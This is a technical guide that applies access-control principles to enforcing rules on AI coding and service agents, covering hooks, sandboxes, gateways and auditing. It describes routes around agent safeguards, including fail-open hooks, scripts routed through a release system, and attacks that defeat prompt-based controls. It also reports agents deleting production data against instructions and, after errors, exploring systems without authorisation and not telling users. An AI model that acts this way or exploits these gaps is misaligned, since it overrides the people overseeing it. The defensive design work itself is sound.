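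## What access-control systems teach about where to enforce a rule

Even after 3,000 clean test runs, an agent might still attempt a production migration in one of every thousand risky tasks. A check outside the model can stop those attempts, but only if the agent can't bypass it. For more than fifty years, specialists in access control, the branch of computer security that covers who may do what to which data, have studied how to build such checks.

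### Anderson's reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. A user with a valid account might write a program to reach somebody else's secrets, so keeping outsiders away from the machines was no longer enough. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) reports an expert panel's recommendations. A coding agent with a shell tool poses a similar problem, since it has legitimate access and can write and run its own programs.

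The panel's central idea was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use data, a program or a device against a list of what each user may do. The list can take the form of a table. Part of the company's might look like this:

| | Payments code | Test database | Production database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Read, write | Read, write, migrate | Read |
| Agent | Read, write | Read, write, migrate | Nothing |
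| Release system | Read | Migrate | Migrate |

The release system is the program that installs new versions of the company's software.

Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

1. It runs on every access.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson counts any program that is allowed to skip the check as part of the security mechanism, so that program must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. Suppose the company's release system uses its own production password to run every migration script it finds in the repository. An agent without that password can still reach live data by committing a script for the release system to run. The release system is therefore part of the mechanism that keeps agents away from live data, even if nobody designed it for that.

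The size requirement exists because attacking a large system can't show that it is secure. Specialist teams had tried to break into existing systems, and every known attempt had succeeded. But Anderson points out that a failed attempt would prove little, since the team might have missed a flaw. Tests of an agent have the same weakness, because an attacker can choose a situation that nobody tested.

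### Complete mediation and fail-safe defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) proposes eight design principles. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. This requires a reliable way to identify who is making each request.

Saltzer and Schroeder also distrust systems that store the result of a check to save time. Suppose a developer approves a migration on a database called payments-db, and the harness stores the approval. If somebody later points that name at the production database, the old approval could let the agent change live data.

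The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. The argument for it turns on which mistakes people notice. Suppose the company writes a list of commands for its agents and forgets one:

| | List of permitted commands | List of forbidden commands |
|---|---|---|
| What somebody forgot | A harmless command, such as a new test tool | A harmful command, such as a second migration tool |
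| What happens | The check blocks it | The check lets it through |
| Who notices | The developer, probably within minutes | Perhaps nobody, until data is missing |

Saltzer and Schroeder describe their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. If a design violates one, somebody should check whether the violation matters.

### Why ordinary software misses checks too

Anderson's example of a failure is GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read a file or print a page, the program had to call the operating system. Most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check didn't run on every access.

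Even if the GCOS III operating system counts as the checking mechanism, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify, and attackers had already broken into it several times. In January 2026, Codex's sandbox had a comparable gap for tools from outside programs.

Missing checks are hard to find because a person who only opens permitted files won't discover that the system would have opened the others too. Saltzer and Schroeder report that attackers had penetrated every general-purpose system in a large set of exercises. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) reports that complete mediation had still "failed to thrive" in practice, whereas giving each user the fewest privileges necessary had become standard.

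The standards body OASIS describes a further difficulty for large organizations in *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that is its latest attempt at a common language for access rules. Companies usually configure their email, network and remote-access systems separately, so changing a policy is expensive and unreliable, and almost nobody can see all the safeguards in force. A company that uses several brands of agent has the same problem, because each brand has its own rules for loading instructions.

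### Separating the decision from its enforcement

One remedy is to make decisions centrally and enforce them in many places. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) applies this to networks where applications or users can reserve capacity on a router. The policy enforcement point, a component in the router, receives a reservation request and forwards it to a policy decision point, usually on a separate server. The decision point applies the rules and returns its decision, and the router accepts or refuses the reservation accordingly.

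The enforcement point has to contact the decision point even if the request contains no information about policy. Otherwise a requester could escape the rules by leaving that information out.

Yavatkar and colleagues don't require every router to enforce the network's policy. Routers at the boundary can enforce it, and those inside can rely on the result. Checks in only a few places can still provide complete mediation, as long as every route passes through at least one of them.

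OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) is a standard for writing access rules and evaluating requests against them. It adds names for the place where people write policy and the place where facts about a request come from:

| Component | Job | Possible example at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Policy administration point | Creates the policy | The security team's policy editor |
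| Policy enforcement point | Intercepts the request and carries out the decision | A gateway in front of the databases |
| Policy decision point | Evaluates the request against the policy | A policy server |
| Policy information point | Supplies facts about the request | An inventory of which databases are live |

The last component matters because modern rules often refer to properties instead of names. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014) defines attribute-based access control as a method in which a system evaluates attributes of the requester, the object, the operation and sometimes the surroundings. The company could write one rule about agents and production databases without listing each one.

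The US standards agency NIST has extended this approach as "zero trust", which means that a request isn't trusted automatically just because it comes from inside the company's network. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) lists facts that a system can check, including the requester's role, the health of the device, the sensitivity of the resource and whether the user is behaving normally. The system keeps reassessing the risk after granting access.

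CyberDefenders' *Zero Trust Architecture* adds that the components exchange decisions over a control channel, separate from the application's own traffic. An agent's context has no such separation. The company's rules and a stranger's web page both reach the model as text, and role labels only influence how much weight the model gives each.

### Following one request through XACML

Suppose the company has installed the gateway from the table, and an agent asks to add a column to a database called payments-test.

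1. Before any request arrives, the security team writes a policy and makes it available to the decision point. The policy lets agents migrate test databases, provided that the gateway makes a backup first.
2. The agent's request reaches the gateway, which is the enforcement point. Nothing has changed in the database yet.
3. A component called the context handler translates the request into XACML's standard form. The requester is an agent, the action is a migration and the resource is payments-test.
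4. The decision point needs to know what kind of database this is. The context handler gets the answer, "test", from the company's inventory.
5. The decision point evaluates the policy and returns Permit, with an obligation to make a backup.
6. The context handler translates the answer for the gateway. The gateway makes the backup and then lets the migration run.

In XACML, an obligation is an action that must accompany the decision. If a migration is permitted with an obligation to make a backup, and the gateway can't make one, it must refuse the migration even though the decision was Permit. XACML defines no standard obligations, so policy writers and gateway developers have to agree on what each one means.

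A policy can also return advice, which the enforcement point may ignore. A sentence in AGENTS.md is roughly equivalent to such advice. Unless something else blocks the migration command, the harness will run it whether or not the model took the sentence into account.

### The four decisions

An XACML decision point can return four answers, and the ACAL draft keeps all of them. Two kinds of enforcement point treat them differently:

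| Decision | Meaning | Deny-biased enforcement point | Permit-biased enforcement point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | The policy allows the request | Allows it, if it can carry out any obligations | Allows it |
| Deny | The policy forbids the request | Refuses | Refuses |
| NotApplicable | No policy matches the request | Refuses | Allows it |
| Indeterminate | The decision point couldn't decide, for example because a policy contains an error | Refuses | Allows it |

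XACML also defines a basic enforcement point but doesn't specify how it should behave after a NotApplicable or Indeterminate decision. An organization that buys one therefore has to find out what its product does in those two cases.

OASIS strongly recommends a catch-all policy that turns NotApplicable into Deny. Many web servers instead treat NotApplicable as permission, which is risky when the same request can take several forms. In a web address, for example, "%61" stands for the letter "a", so a policy that forbids "/admin" may not match "/%61dmin", although the server opens the same page for both. OASIS considers the permissive setting safe only if every application writes its requests exactly as the policy expects or the matching rules cover every variation.

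An agent with a shell has even more variations. It can type a migration command, put the command in a script, or write a new program that changes the database directly. A check that searches for the usual command would not match the new program, so a permissive default would let it run.

### How a missing fact turns Deny into Permit

A deny-biased enforcement point doesn't protect against every gap. Suppose the company's policy has two rules:

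- Permit agents to run migrations.
- Deny the request if the database's label is "production".

The company combines its rules with XACML's deny-overrides method, under which one Deny outweighs any Permit. Suppose somebody creates a live database and forgets to label it. By default, XACML treats a missing attribute as an empty set of values, which matches nothing. The rule about production therefore returns NotApplicable, and the general rule returns Permit. The combined answer is an explicit Permit, so the gateway allows the migration.

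The policy writer can mark the label as required, so that a missing label makes the result Indeterminate. A safer policy has a single rule that permits migrations only on databases labelled "test". The table shows what a deny-biased gateway would do under each version:

| Label on the database | Permit all, deny production | Same rules, label required | Permit only test |
|---|---|---|---|
| test | Allows | Allows | Allows |
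| production | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| None | Allows | Refuses | Refuses |
| live | Allows | Allows | Refuses |

The last row covers a team that uses its own word for production. In a similar example from OASIS, a rule lets everyone in an engineering department except secretaries change the source code. After a merger, the department also includes administrative assistants, who do the same job as the secretaries but can change the code unless somebody rewrites the rule. OASIS advises avoiding such negative rules where possible.

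"Never run a migration against the production database" is a negative rule too. This wording is natural for instructing a model, which can often work out that "live" means production. For a program that compares labels, the company should instead state where migrations are allowed.

### An instruction file has no enforcement point

The people who edit AGENTS.md act as a policy administration point, and the harness distributes what they write. The model then has to both interpret each rule, as a decision point would, and obey it, as an enforcement point would.

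Combining those two jobs isn't the main weakness, since Yavatkar and colleagues allow both components to sit in the same router. The trouble is that the model is also the requester. It decides whether its own command is acceptable, and the harness then runs the command. An instruction file falls short of all three of Anderson's requirements:

- The model may act without consulting the rule, and can't consult it if the harness never loaded it.
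- Other text in the context can undermine the rule, as the false operator message did in Chen's experiment.
- Nobody can analyse a large language model completely enough to show that it will always obey.

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this method "Pretty Please policy enforcement". Baracaldo describes an incident in which an agent deleted production data despite a clear instruction to change nothing, and blames the operator's reliance on an instruction where access control was needed.

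The model can still be useful as a decision point, since it can apply a rule to a situation the rule's author didn't foresee. But in the Skilder study, agents paid some refunds too early even after retrieving the refund policy, until a guard outside the model blocked such payments.

### Testing the lessons on agents

#### Put the check where all the routes meet

Complete mediation is a reason to put the check at the resource rather than in each tool. If the production database rejects the agent's account, the agent is blocked whether it uses a migration tool, a shell command or a program it has just written. Checking each tool instead would require a list of every route to the database, and nobody can be sure that such a list is complete.

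The check works only if the database can distinguish agents from people. Anderson assumes that the system reliably identifies every user, but a coding agent often runs under the developer's own account. The agent's requests then appear to come from the developer, so the database can't apply the top two rows of the company's access table separately. An agent can also bypass the check through the release system until somebody reviews the scripts that system runs.

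A check at the resource also has less information. The database receives a command from an account, but not the developer's request or an approval given in conversation. A check in the harness can use the request and the approval, but it covers only the actions that pass through the harness in a recognisable form. A company can use both kinds of check, just as Yavatkar and colleagues let a router combine a local decision with one from the central server.

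Restricting what the agent can do makes any check easier. Anderson thought that the computers of his time could protect a database from users who could only submit queries, but not from users who could also write programs. An agent with one narrow migration tool and no shell is much closer to the query-only users.

#### Refuse by default where the permitted list is short

The list of actions an agent may take on the production database could be empty, so refusing by default there would block almost no useful work. Refusing by default for the whole session would be impractical, because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls to open files, search code and run tests, and the company has written no rule about most of them. If the harness refused every action that no rule mentioned, the developer would soon turn the check off.

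Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this problem with another principle, that protection must be easy to use or people won't apply it correctly. The company should therefore refuse access by default only to resources where a mistake would do serious harm and there are few legitimate uses.

#### Report when no rule matched

XACML distinguishes "the policy allows this" (Permit) from "no policy covers this" (NotApplicable). An agent harness normally doesn't, because it loads instruction files by name and location and doesn't compare each rule with each action. When no rule covers an action, the agent continues, much as it would behind a permit-biased enforcement point. An unreadable file resembles XACML's Indeterminate result, and harnesses that silently skip one also fail open, so the error results in permission.

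The company should name the actions that must always have a rule, such as database changes and messages to outsiders, and report a missing match only for those. Logging every action that has no matching rule would be simple, but a session of 200 tool calls might produce 198 such entries, and the one that mattered would be easy to miss.

### Where the analogy fails

Access control works by intercepting a request and deciding whether to allow it. Some rules for agents give it nothing suitable to intercept.

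The cents rule is about how well the agent does work it is already allowed to do. The agent may write to the payments code, so it has permission to save a file there whether the amount in it is 1999 or 19.99. XACML can base a decision on a resource's contents, but only on values that a program can find and compare. Whether 1999 is the right price in cents or a wrong price of $1,999 depends on the surrounding code. A test that charges and refunds a sample order would catch the mistake better than any check on saving files.

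Rules that require an action are different, because an agent that forgets to act makes no request for a check to intercept. If the company required a test for every new function, a check could only block a later step, such as merging the code, until the test existed. XACML's obligations have the same limit, since they take effect only when somebody makes a request.

The customer-data rule depends on where information came from. An agent may be allowed to read a customer's record and to email a supplier, yet break the rule by copying the record into the email. Saltzer and Schroeder call control over information after its release "putting strings on information", and they found such systems rare and incomplete. One of them, ADEPT, labelled each output file with the highest secrecy level of the data that went into it.

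That method would quickly become too restrictive for an agent. Once the agent had read a single customer record to investigate a failed refund, the harness would have to treat everything the agent wrote afterwards as customer data. This would prevent leaks but also block a harmless email about an unrelated bug. To release the email, somebody would have to judge whether it contained anything about a customer.

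An access-control system can enforce a rule about the order of events by keeping a record of them. A single refund request doesn't show whether the customer has already declined a credit, but a policy information point can store that history and supply it as a fact. The guard in the Skilder study worked this way. However, somebody must define the correct order in advance, and agents often change their plans as they learn more. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue for complete mediation in agents but warn that fixed, hand-written policies soon become inadequate for such work.

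Some rules have no exact definition. Baracaldo separates strict policies from fuzzy ones, and hard enforcement, which is predictable, from soft enforcement, which relies on a model's judgment. A program can reliably block a list of forbidden words, but a company that wants to prevent hateful speech or flattery has to accept a model that is sometimes wrong. Soft enforcement is reasonable for fuzzy rules, but the ban on production migrations is precise enough for hard enforcement.

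## Choosing where to enforce each rule in an agent

A company can stop an agent's action in at least seven places, from the list of tools the agent receives to the tests that run on its finished code. Where it should enforce a given rule depends on how a program could recognise a violation, how much harm one violation could do, and whether anyone could undo it.

### A procedure for each rule

1. Describe a violation as an action on a particular resource. For the migration rule, this is a command that changes the structure of the live database.
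2. Decide how a program could recognise it. For the migration, a single action is enough. A refund paid before the customer has declined a credit shows up only in a sequence of actions. Recognising a rude reply to a customer takes judgment.
3. Estimate what one violation would cost, including harm to people outside the company.
4. Work out whether someone could undo it, and how quickly. A reviewer can correct a line of code in minutes, but nobody can recall an email.
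5. Use the table below to choose a type of check.
6. List the legitimate work that the check would also block, and give that work another route.

| How a program can recognise a violation | Cheap and easy to undo | Costly or hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| From one action | A test or other check before merging | Permissions on the target system, or no tool for the job |
| From a sequence | A review of the agent's log | A guard that records earlier steps and can block the next one |
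| Only by judgment | Written guidance and ordinary review | Fewer ways to do harm, a model-based check and a person's approval |

A check can be justified even if agents almost never break the rule, provided that breaking it is expensive. Suppose an agent attempts a production migration in one of a thousand tasks, and recovery would cost $200,000. Giving agents a separate database account might take a day, which is clearly worth it. If 50 of the thousand tasks produce decimal amounts and a reviewer fixes each for $40, the fixes total only $2,000.

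Whether someone can undo a violation determines when the check has to run. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) identifies seven points in an agent's work, from forming a plan to sealing the audit record, where supervising software should be able to observe and, if necessary, interrupt. The fifth is the moment a tool call takes effect outside the agent. Until then, blocking the call is enough, but afterwards somebody has to reverse the result. A log is therefore adequate for mistakes that colleagues can fix the next day, but the check on a production migration has to run before the call takes effect, because a log would only show what was lost.

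### Precise rules and vague rules

Baracaldo distinguishes strict from fuzzy policies and hard from soft enforcement, as part of a framework that also considers where in the software enforcement happens. Systems that break a task into small steps, check each one and redo it if necessary fall between hard and soft enforcement.

A precise rule should not rely only on "Pretty Please" enforcement, which is a request to the model. Baracaldo thinks this is common because it is so easy. Anyone can write any rule into a prompt, and the rule looks enforced because the agent usually follows it.

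Repeating the request or training the model to follow it better may reduce violations, but the company still has only one layer of protection. Adding a second model may not solve this. Baracaldo describes an attack called FragFuse that defeated both prompt-based access control in four agents and three guard systems built to protect agents.

The paper reviews existing work and reports no new experiments. Baracaldo works for IBM, and some of the paper's examples of good practice are IBM products, but the argument for firmly enforcing precise rules doesn't depend on those examples.

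Baracaldo's framework doesn't cover whether a program can recognise a violation, which the company needs to know. The cents rule, for example, is precise but hard to check from one edited file. The framework also doesn't account for how much harm a violation would do, so the company can't use it to decide which precise rules are worth the effort of a firm check.

### Seven places for a check

| Place | What it can check | What it doesn't cover | What happens if it fails |
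|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a tool | Nothing during the session, because the agent never has the tool | The same work done with the remaining tools | Nothing can crash, but a configuration mistake can leave the tool in place |
| Permission rule in the harness | The tool's name and its arguments | What a program does once it is running | An action that matches no rule gets the default treatment |
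| Hook before a tool call | The tool, its arguments, the current folder and sometimes the subagent | Calls that the harness doesn't send to the hook | By default, the call usually goes ahead |
| Sandbox | The files and network addresses that a command uses | Tools that run outside the sandbox | Depends on the harness, so the company should test it |
| Tool gateway | Calls to the outside tools behind it | The agent's built-in tools, such as the shell | The tools become unreachable, if the gateway is the only route |
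| Permissions on the target system | The account and the operation | Other accounts that have access | A database that is down can't run a migration either |
| Check before merging | The finished code and its test results | Anything the agent did while working | The merge waits, if the check is compulsory |

Permission rules are the simplest way to forbid a command. The sample Codex policy in *Policy-as-Code for Coding Agents* (Vaughan, 2026) forbids the rm command, which deletes files, and requires approval for git push. Administrators set these rules in requirements.toml, and users can't override them. In Claude Code, a filter can limit a hook to certain commands. However, Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, as of November 2026, calls this filter "best-effort" and recommends permission rules for anything that must always be allowed or denied.

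Approval rules need a plan for sessions where nobody is present to approve actions. According to Vaughan's *PermissionRequest Hooks as a Programmatic Policy Engine* (2026), a non-interactive Codex session treats any action that needs new approval as a failure and reports the error. That is safe, but an overnight job will stop at the first such action.

Some approvals also depend on how a tool's developer has labelled it. According to OpenAI's March 2026 documentation, Codex always requires approval for a tool labelled as destructive. A migration tool without that label wouldn't trigger this safeguard.

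Codex's default sandbox lets the agent write in its working folder but blocks network access, which stops shell commands from sending out customer data. Subagents inherit the parent's sandbox policy, although a custom agent's definition can set a different one.

A tool gateway sits between agents and outside tools, so one policy can cover several brands of agent. Companies can confuse it with a model gateway, which sits between the agent and the model. The online guide Agentic Software Engineering used to recommend model gateways for monitoring but now prefers hooks, because a model gateway can't observe calls to MCP tools or edits to local files.

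### When a hook crashes or runs out of time

In both Claude Code and Codex, a hook can block a tool call by returning an explicit denial or exiting with code 2. An exit code is the number a program returns when it finishes. By convention 1 means an error, so a developer might reasonably have a hook exit with 1 when it finds a forbidden command. Vaughan's *Hook Gotchas* (2026) warns that Codex treats this as a broken hook and runs the command anyway. Claude Code normally does the same.

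| Situation | Claude Code, November 2026 | Codex, April to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The hook crashes, times out or returns invalid output | The call continues to the normal permission checks | The call continues |
| A setting to block the call when the hook fails | Yes, for hooks that run a command or send a web request | None in OpenAI's notes on hook settings |
| The hook asks for a person to decide | Claude Code asks the user | Codex reports an error and the call continues |
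| The hook runs in the background | It can't block the call | It can't block the call |
| Someone changes the hook's definition | The change normally takes effect automatically | Codex skips the hook until someone reviews it, unless administrators manage it |

The Codex entries come from OpenAI's *Hooks* as it stood in May 2026 and from two articles by Vaughan. *Codex CLI Hooks* (Vaughan, 2026) says that letting the call continue after a failure is a design principle. *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (Vaughan, 2026) covers background hooks, which Codex didn't support in May.

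Vaughan explains this choice as a preference for a working agent with a broken hook over an agent that can't do anything. That makes sense for a hook that tidies formatting, but it is a poor default for a hook that protects live data, because many failures don't go away on their own. A mistyped path to the script, for example, disables the hook for every call until somebody notices.

Since version 2.1.295, Claude Code has had an `onFailure` setting that can block a tool call when its hook fails. With the value "block", a missing script, a crash, a timeout or invalid output stops the call. Anthropic suggests testing this by leaving the script missing and asking Claude to run a harmless command, which Claude Code should refuse. The drawback is that one bug in a hook for the shell tool can stop all shell commands. The default time limit for these hooks is ten minutes, so a company will usually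 want to set a shorter one.

Claude Code has two exceptions. A hook written as a function in an Agent SDK program blocks the call if it times out. On Windows without Git Bash, a failed command hook can also block the call, so the same broken hook may block calls on one developer's laptop but not on another's.

A hook can also lose its effect when a company copies it from one product to the other. Suppose the company's Claude Code hook answers "ask" to make the developer confirm any migration. In May 2026, Codex accepted that answer but didn't support it, so it would mark the hook as failed and run the migration.

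Central management prevents developers from turning a hook off but doesn't ensure that the hook works. OpenAI notes that Codex doesn't distribute the scripts for managed hooks, so companies have to install them by other means. On a laptop that has the policy but not the script, the hook would fail on every call.

Even a working hook in Codex isn't a complete barrier. In May 2026, Codex ran hooks before simple shell commands, file edits and MCP calls, but not before web searches or some other shell commands. OpenAI calls these hooks a guardrail because the agent can often do equivalent work with another tool.

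### Placing the company's three rules

#### Production migrations

One action breaks the migration rule, and the damage could be severe and slow to repair. The check therefore belongs in the database's own permissions, where the tool the agent uses makes no difference. The company needs to:

- give agents their own database account, separate from the developers' accounts
- let that account migrate test databases and nothing else
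- keep production passwords off the machines where agents run
- have a person approve each migration script before the release system runs it

Tallam recommends credentials that expire quickly and carry only the rights the current action needs. A copied password would then soon be useless. A permission rule or hook can still serve as a second check, since the agent can get an earlier and clearer explanation from it than from a database error. Because the company doesn't depend on this second check, it matters less that a hook may fail open.

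#### Integer cents

A wrong amount is easy to fix until the code reaches customers, so the last good place for a check is just before merging. A useful test would charge $19.99, confirm that the stored value is 1999 cents, refund part of it and check the remainder. It should also cover amounts that don't divide evenly, such as a $10.00 order refunded in three parts of 333, 333 and 334 cents, and confirm that the parts add up to 1000.

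A person should write or at least review these tests, because an agent's own tests can share its mistakes, as Codex's did in Dhuri's study.

Making the database column an integer doesn't reliably keep out a value like 19.99. Some databases round it to 20 instead of rejecting it, and the payments code would read that as 20 cents.

Tests can't cover every case, so much still depends on the agent following the written rule. A hook can add that rule to the context whenever the agent edits a payments file, without blocking anything. Anthropic recommends phrasing it as a factual statement, such as "The payments service stores money as integer cents". Text from a hook that reads like a system command can trigger the model's defences against prompt injection, and the model may then show the text to the user instead of following it.

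#### Customer data

The customer-data rule is the hardest to place because a violation may be impossible to undo, and recognising one often takes judgment. The company can start by limiting where agents can send data, with no network access by default and a short list of approved destinations. It can then check what agents send to those destinations.

That outbound check can combine several methods. Baracaldo gives the example of removing names and Social Security numbers, a precise rule that pattern matching can enforce, with approximate matching to catch variations. A model can look for less regular content, such as a paraphrased complaint that identifies the customer.

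Any such filter will make mistakes in both directions. Suppose agents send 10,000 messages a month to outsiders, 20 of them contain customer data, and a person takes two minutes to review each message the filter stops. The figures below are invented to show the trade-off:

| | Moderate filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real violations stopped | 90% | 99% |
| Share of harmless messages stopped | 1% | 5% |
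| Violations stopped | 18 | 19.8 |
| Violations missed | 2 | 0.2 |
| Harmless messages stopped | 100 | 499 |
| Review time | 4 hours | 17 hours |

Even with the moderate filter, about 85% of stopped messages are harmless, because few messages contain customer data. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start approving messages without reading them. Sending fewer messages helps more than adjusting the filter. If the company cut harmless messages by 90%, the moderate filter would stop only about 10 of them a month.

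A filter also lacks information about where a message came from. Tallam points out that data loss prevention tools inspect content as it leaves but can't evaluate the plan that produced it. One solution is to use two sessions, one that can read customer records but can't send anything out, and another that can send messages but can't read the records. A person or a narrow program would then decide what passes between them.

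### Rules about the order of steps

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) presents a system for rules about the order of steps. The system turns a written policy into a flowchart. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second model reads the conversation, finds the first step in the flowchart that the agent hasn't completed, and tells the agent what to do next. Ordinary code tracks the current position in the flowchart.

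They tested it with GPT-5.4 on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, and compared it with PolicyGuard, which examines only the agent's attempts to change something. The first row below shows how many of each policy's requirements call for steps in a fixed order. The other rows show the share of tasks the agent got right in all four attempts.

| | Airline | Shop | Phone company |
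|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements with a fixed order | 4.7% | 3.6% | 54.0% |
| No check | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

PolicyGuide's big gain was at the phone company. Support agents there diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to try and then verify the result, often without changing anything themselves. A check that runs only when the agent makes a change can't correct a mistake in those steps. At the airline, where the order of steps rarely matters, PolicyGuard was slightly better at preventing forbidden changes, scoring 100% on those tasks to PolicyGuide's 91.7%. The company should therefore find out how many of its rules depend on order before it builds anything as elaborate as PolicyGuide.

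Putting the flowchart in the agent's own prompt worked less well than giving it to a separate model. In a smaller set of 40 phone-company tasks, it raised success only from 25% to 32.5%, compared with 67.5% for the full system. On the shop's tasks, success fell from 57.5% to 35%. With a separate model that had only the original policy text, success on the phone-company tasks was 35%. Most of the benefit therefore required both the flowchart and the separate model.

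PolicyGuide adds at least one model call for every customer message, and each call includes the whole policy and flowchart. Kang and colleagues describe the tested version as advisory. It steers a cooperative agent but doesn't guarantee that a forbidden payment will fail, so a spending limit would still need a check that refuses every payment above it.

Tallam's design would go further by comparing the agent's whole plan with its authority and tracking what the agent has already read. It would block an action if any required check couldn't run. A partial implementation made decisions in a few millionths of a second, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. Nobody had yet tested the full design on a working agent, and it needs access to the agent's plan, which most current products don't offer.

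### Firm checks that block legitimate work

In the airline tests, Kang and colleagues also tried ToolGuard, which turns a policy into fixed program code. On tasks where the agent should refuse a change, it raised the success rate from 86.5% to 96.9%, but on tasks where the change was permitted, it cut the rate from 43.3% to 21.2%. A company that measured only prevented violations would have missed that drop.

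The agent completed five of the 26 permitted changes in all four attempts both with and without ToolGuard, so the code mainly caused failures on tasks that the agent had been getting right only some of the time. PolicyGuard, which uses a model to judge each change, prevented every forbidden change and left the completion rate for permitted ones at 44.2%. Kang and colleagues were comparing ToolGuard with their own system, and a test of one set of code on 50 tasks can't show that fixed checks always lower the completion rate for permitted changes this much.

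Even carefully designed security can reduce how many tasks an agent completes. Tallam cites CaMeL, a system that stops untrusted text from changing what an agent does. It completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% without the protection. Whether that reduction is acceptable depends on what an attack could do.

The objection is weak against the migration rule, because agents' scripts can go through the release system. For emergencies, the company can follow the hospital practice that Baracaldo calls "break-the-glass", which lets an emergency doctor open the chart of another doctor's patient. During an outage, an engineer could use a special account that records everything they do.

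A check can also do something milder than refuse an action. Tallam's alternatives include pausing, asking a person, changing the arguments and reducing what the agent may access. For example, if an agent tries to email a full customer table to an approved supplier, a gateway could remove the columns the supplier doesn't need.

### Rules that are too vague for code

Some rules can't become code, but many vague rules have a precise part that can. For example, "Never send customer data outside the company" bans sending Social Security numbers, which a program can block. It also bans revealing who a customer is, which takes judgment, so the company can leave that part to a model and a reviewer.

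Models can help translate written rules into code. One project in Baracaldo's survey has a model turn the terms of a health insurance policy into Prolog, a language for logical rules. A program then evaluates each claim against those rules. PolicyGuide instead uses a flowchart to fix the order of the steps and a model to judge whether the agent has completed each one.

Many of the model-written scripts in Voria and colleagues' study were wrong, and a wrong translation looks just as official as a correct one. A person should therefore test each generated check on examples it should allow as well as examples it should block.

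Claude Code offers hooks in which a Claude model makes the judgment, and Anthropic recommends them for decisions that can't be written as fixed code. These hooks are still soft enforcement, and `onFailure` doesn't apply to them. They are better suited to enforcing a rule such as "be polite to customers" than to serving as the only barrier in front of live data.

### Why the written rule still matters

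Baracaldo doesn't object to putting rules in prompts as guidance, because they help the model choose a suitable plan. An agent that knows it can't migrate the production database can write a migration script for the release system from the start. Without the written rule, it may build the refund feature around a direct change to the database and discover the problem only when the database rejects the change.

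What an agent does after a security check refuses an action also matters. One study in Baracaldo's survey exposed agents to ordinary errors, such as a missing file. In 64.7% of the runs where an agent met such an error, it went on to do something dangerous, such as exploring systems without authorisation. More than half the time, it didn't tell the user. A refusal is a different kind of error, so the rate may not be the same, but an unexplained "access denied" gives the agent little reason to stop.

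The company should therefore include the next step in the refusal message, such as "Agents can't migrate production. Commit the script and ask a reviewer to approve it." Claude Code passes the reason for a hook's denial to the model. A database usually returns only a short error, so in that case the explanation has to be in the instruction file.

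## Auditing the coverage of a set of rules

The company has decided where to write each rule and what should enforce it, but it doesn't yet know whether every session matches the plan. An audit checks each rule against each kind of session:

1. List the rules. Describe a violation of each as something visible in a file, a command log or a database record. Note every place where the company has written or enforced the rule.
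2. List the session types in use, including subagents, scheduled jobs and every brand of agent. Developers tend to mention only the sessions they work in, so search the CI configuration for the rest.
3. Predict from the documentation which rules load in each session type.
4. Measure what loaded.
5. Test whether agents follow the loaded rules, and whether the checks outside the model stop a violation.
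6. Fix each gap, or have a named person accept it and record the reason.
7. Repeat after updates to the harness, the model or the rules.

Predicting the answers in the third step is worthwhile even though the measurements in the fourth will replace them, because a mismatch means that somebody has misread the documentation, found a bug or measured the wrong session. But predictions alone aren't enough. *Auditable Agents* (2026) notes that a scan before deployment can flag likely problems, such as an email skill that keeps no log, but can't guarantee what will happen when the agent runs.

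Whoever makes the predictions should read the documentation for the version the company has installed, rather than a summary of it. Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that an automated summary described three real product features as non-existent.

### Tools for measuring what loaded

The Claude Code entries below describe October 2026, and the Codex entry describes May 2026.

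| Tool | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| `/context` in Claude Code | Which instruction files loaded at launch | Whether a subfolder's file loaded later |
| InstructionsLoaded hook in Claude Code | Which CLAUDE.md and rules files loaded, when and why | Anything about a session that skips hooks |
| Codex's logs | Which instruction files Codex loaded | Whether the model followed them |
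| Captured model request | The exact text the harness sent | What the model maker's server added |
| Asking the agent | That the model can produce the rule | Where the model got it |
| Marker test | That an instruction reached the model and the model acted on it | Why a marker is missing |

In Claude Code, `/context` lists the loaded files under "Memory files". A subfolder's CLAUDE.md never appears there, but the terminal shows a "Loaded" line with its path when it loads. `/memory` is less useful for confirming that a file loaded, because it also lists user and project CLAUDE.md files that don't exist yet.

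The InstructionsLoaded hook suits an audit better because it runs unattended. The company can install it on developers' machines and log which instruction files load during ordinary work. An empty log doesn't prove that a job received no instructions, because the hook doesn't run in bare mode. Anthropic says the hook covers CLAUDE.md and rules files, so a company that relies on AGENTS.md should first confirm that those files appear in its log.

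For Codex, OpenAI points auditors to `codex-tui.log`, or to the latest session file if the user has turned on session logging. Codex's status screen is weaker evidence because it could list a file that Codex had cut or never opened, as of August 2025.

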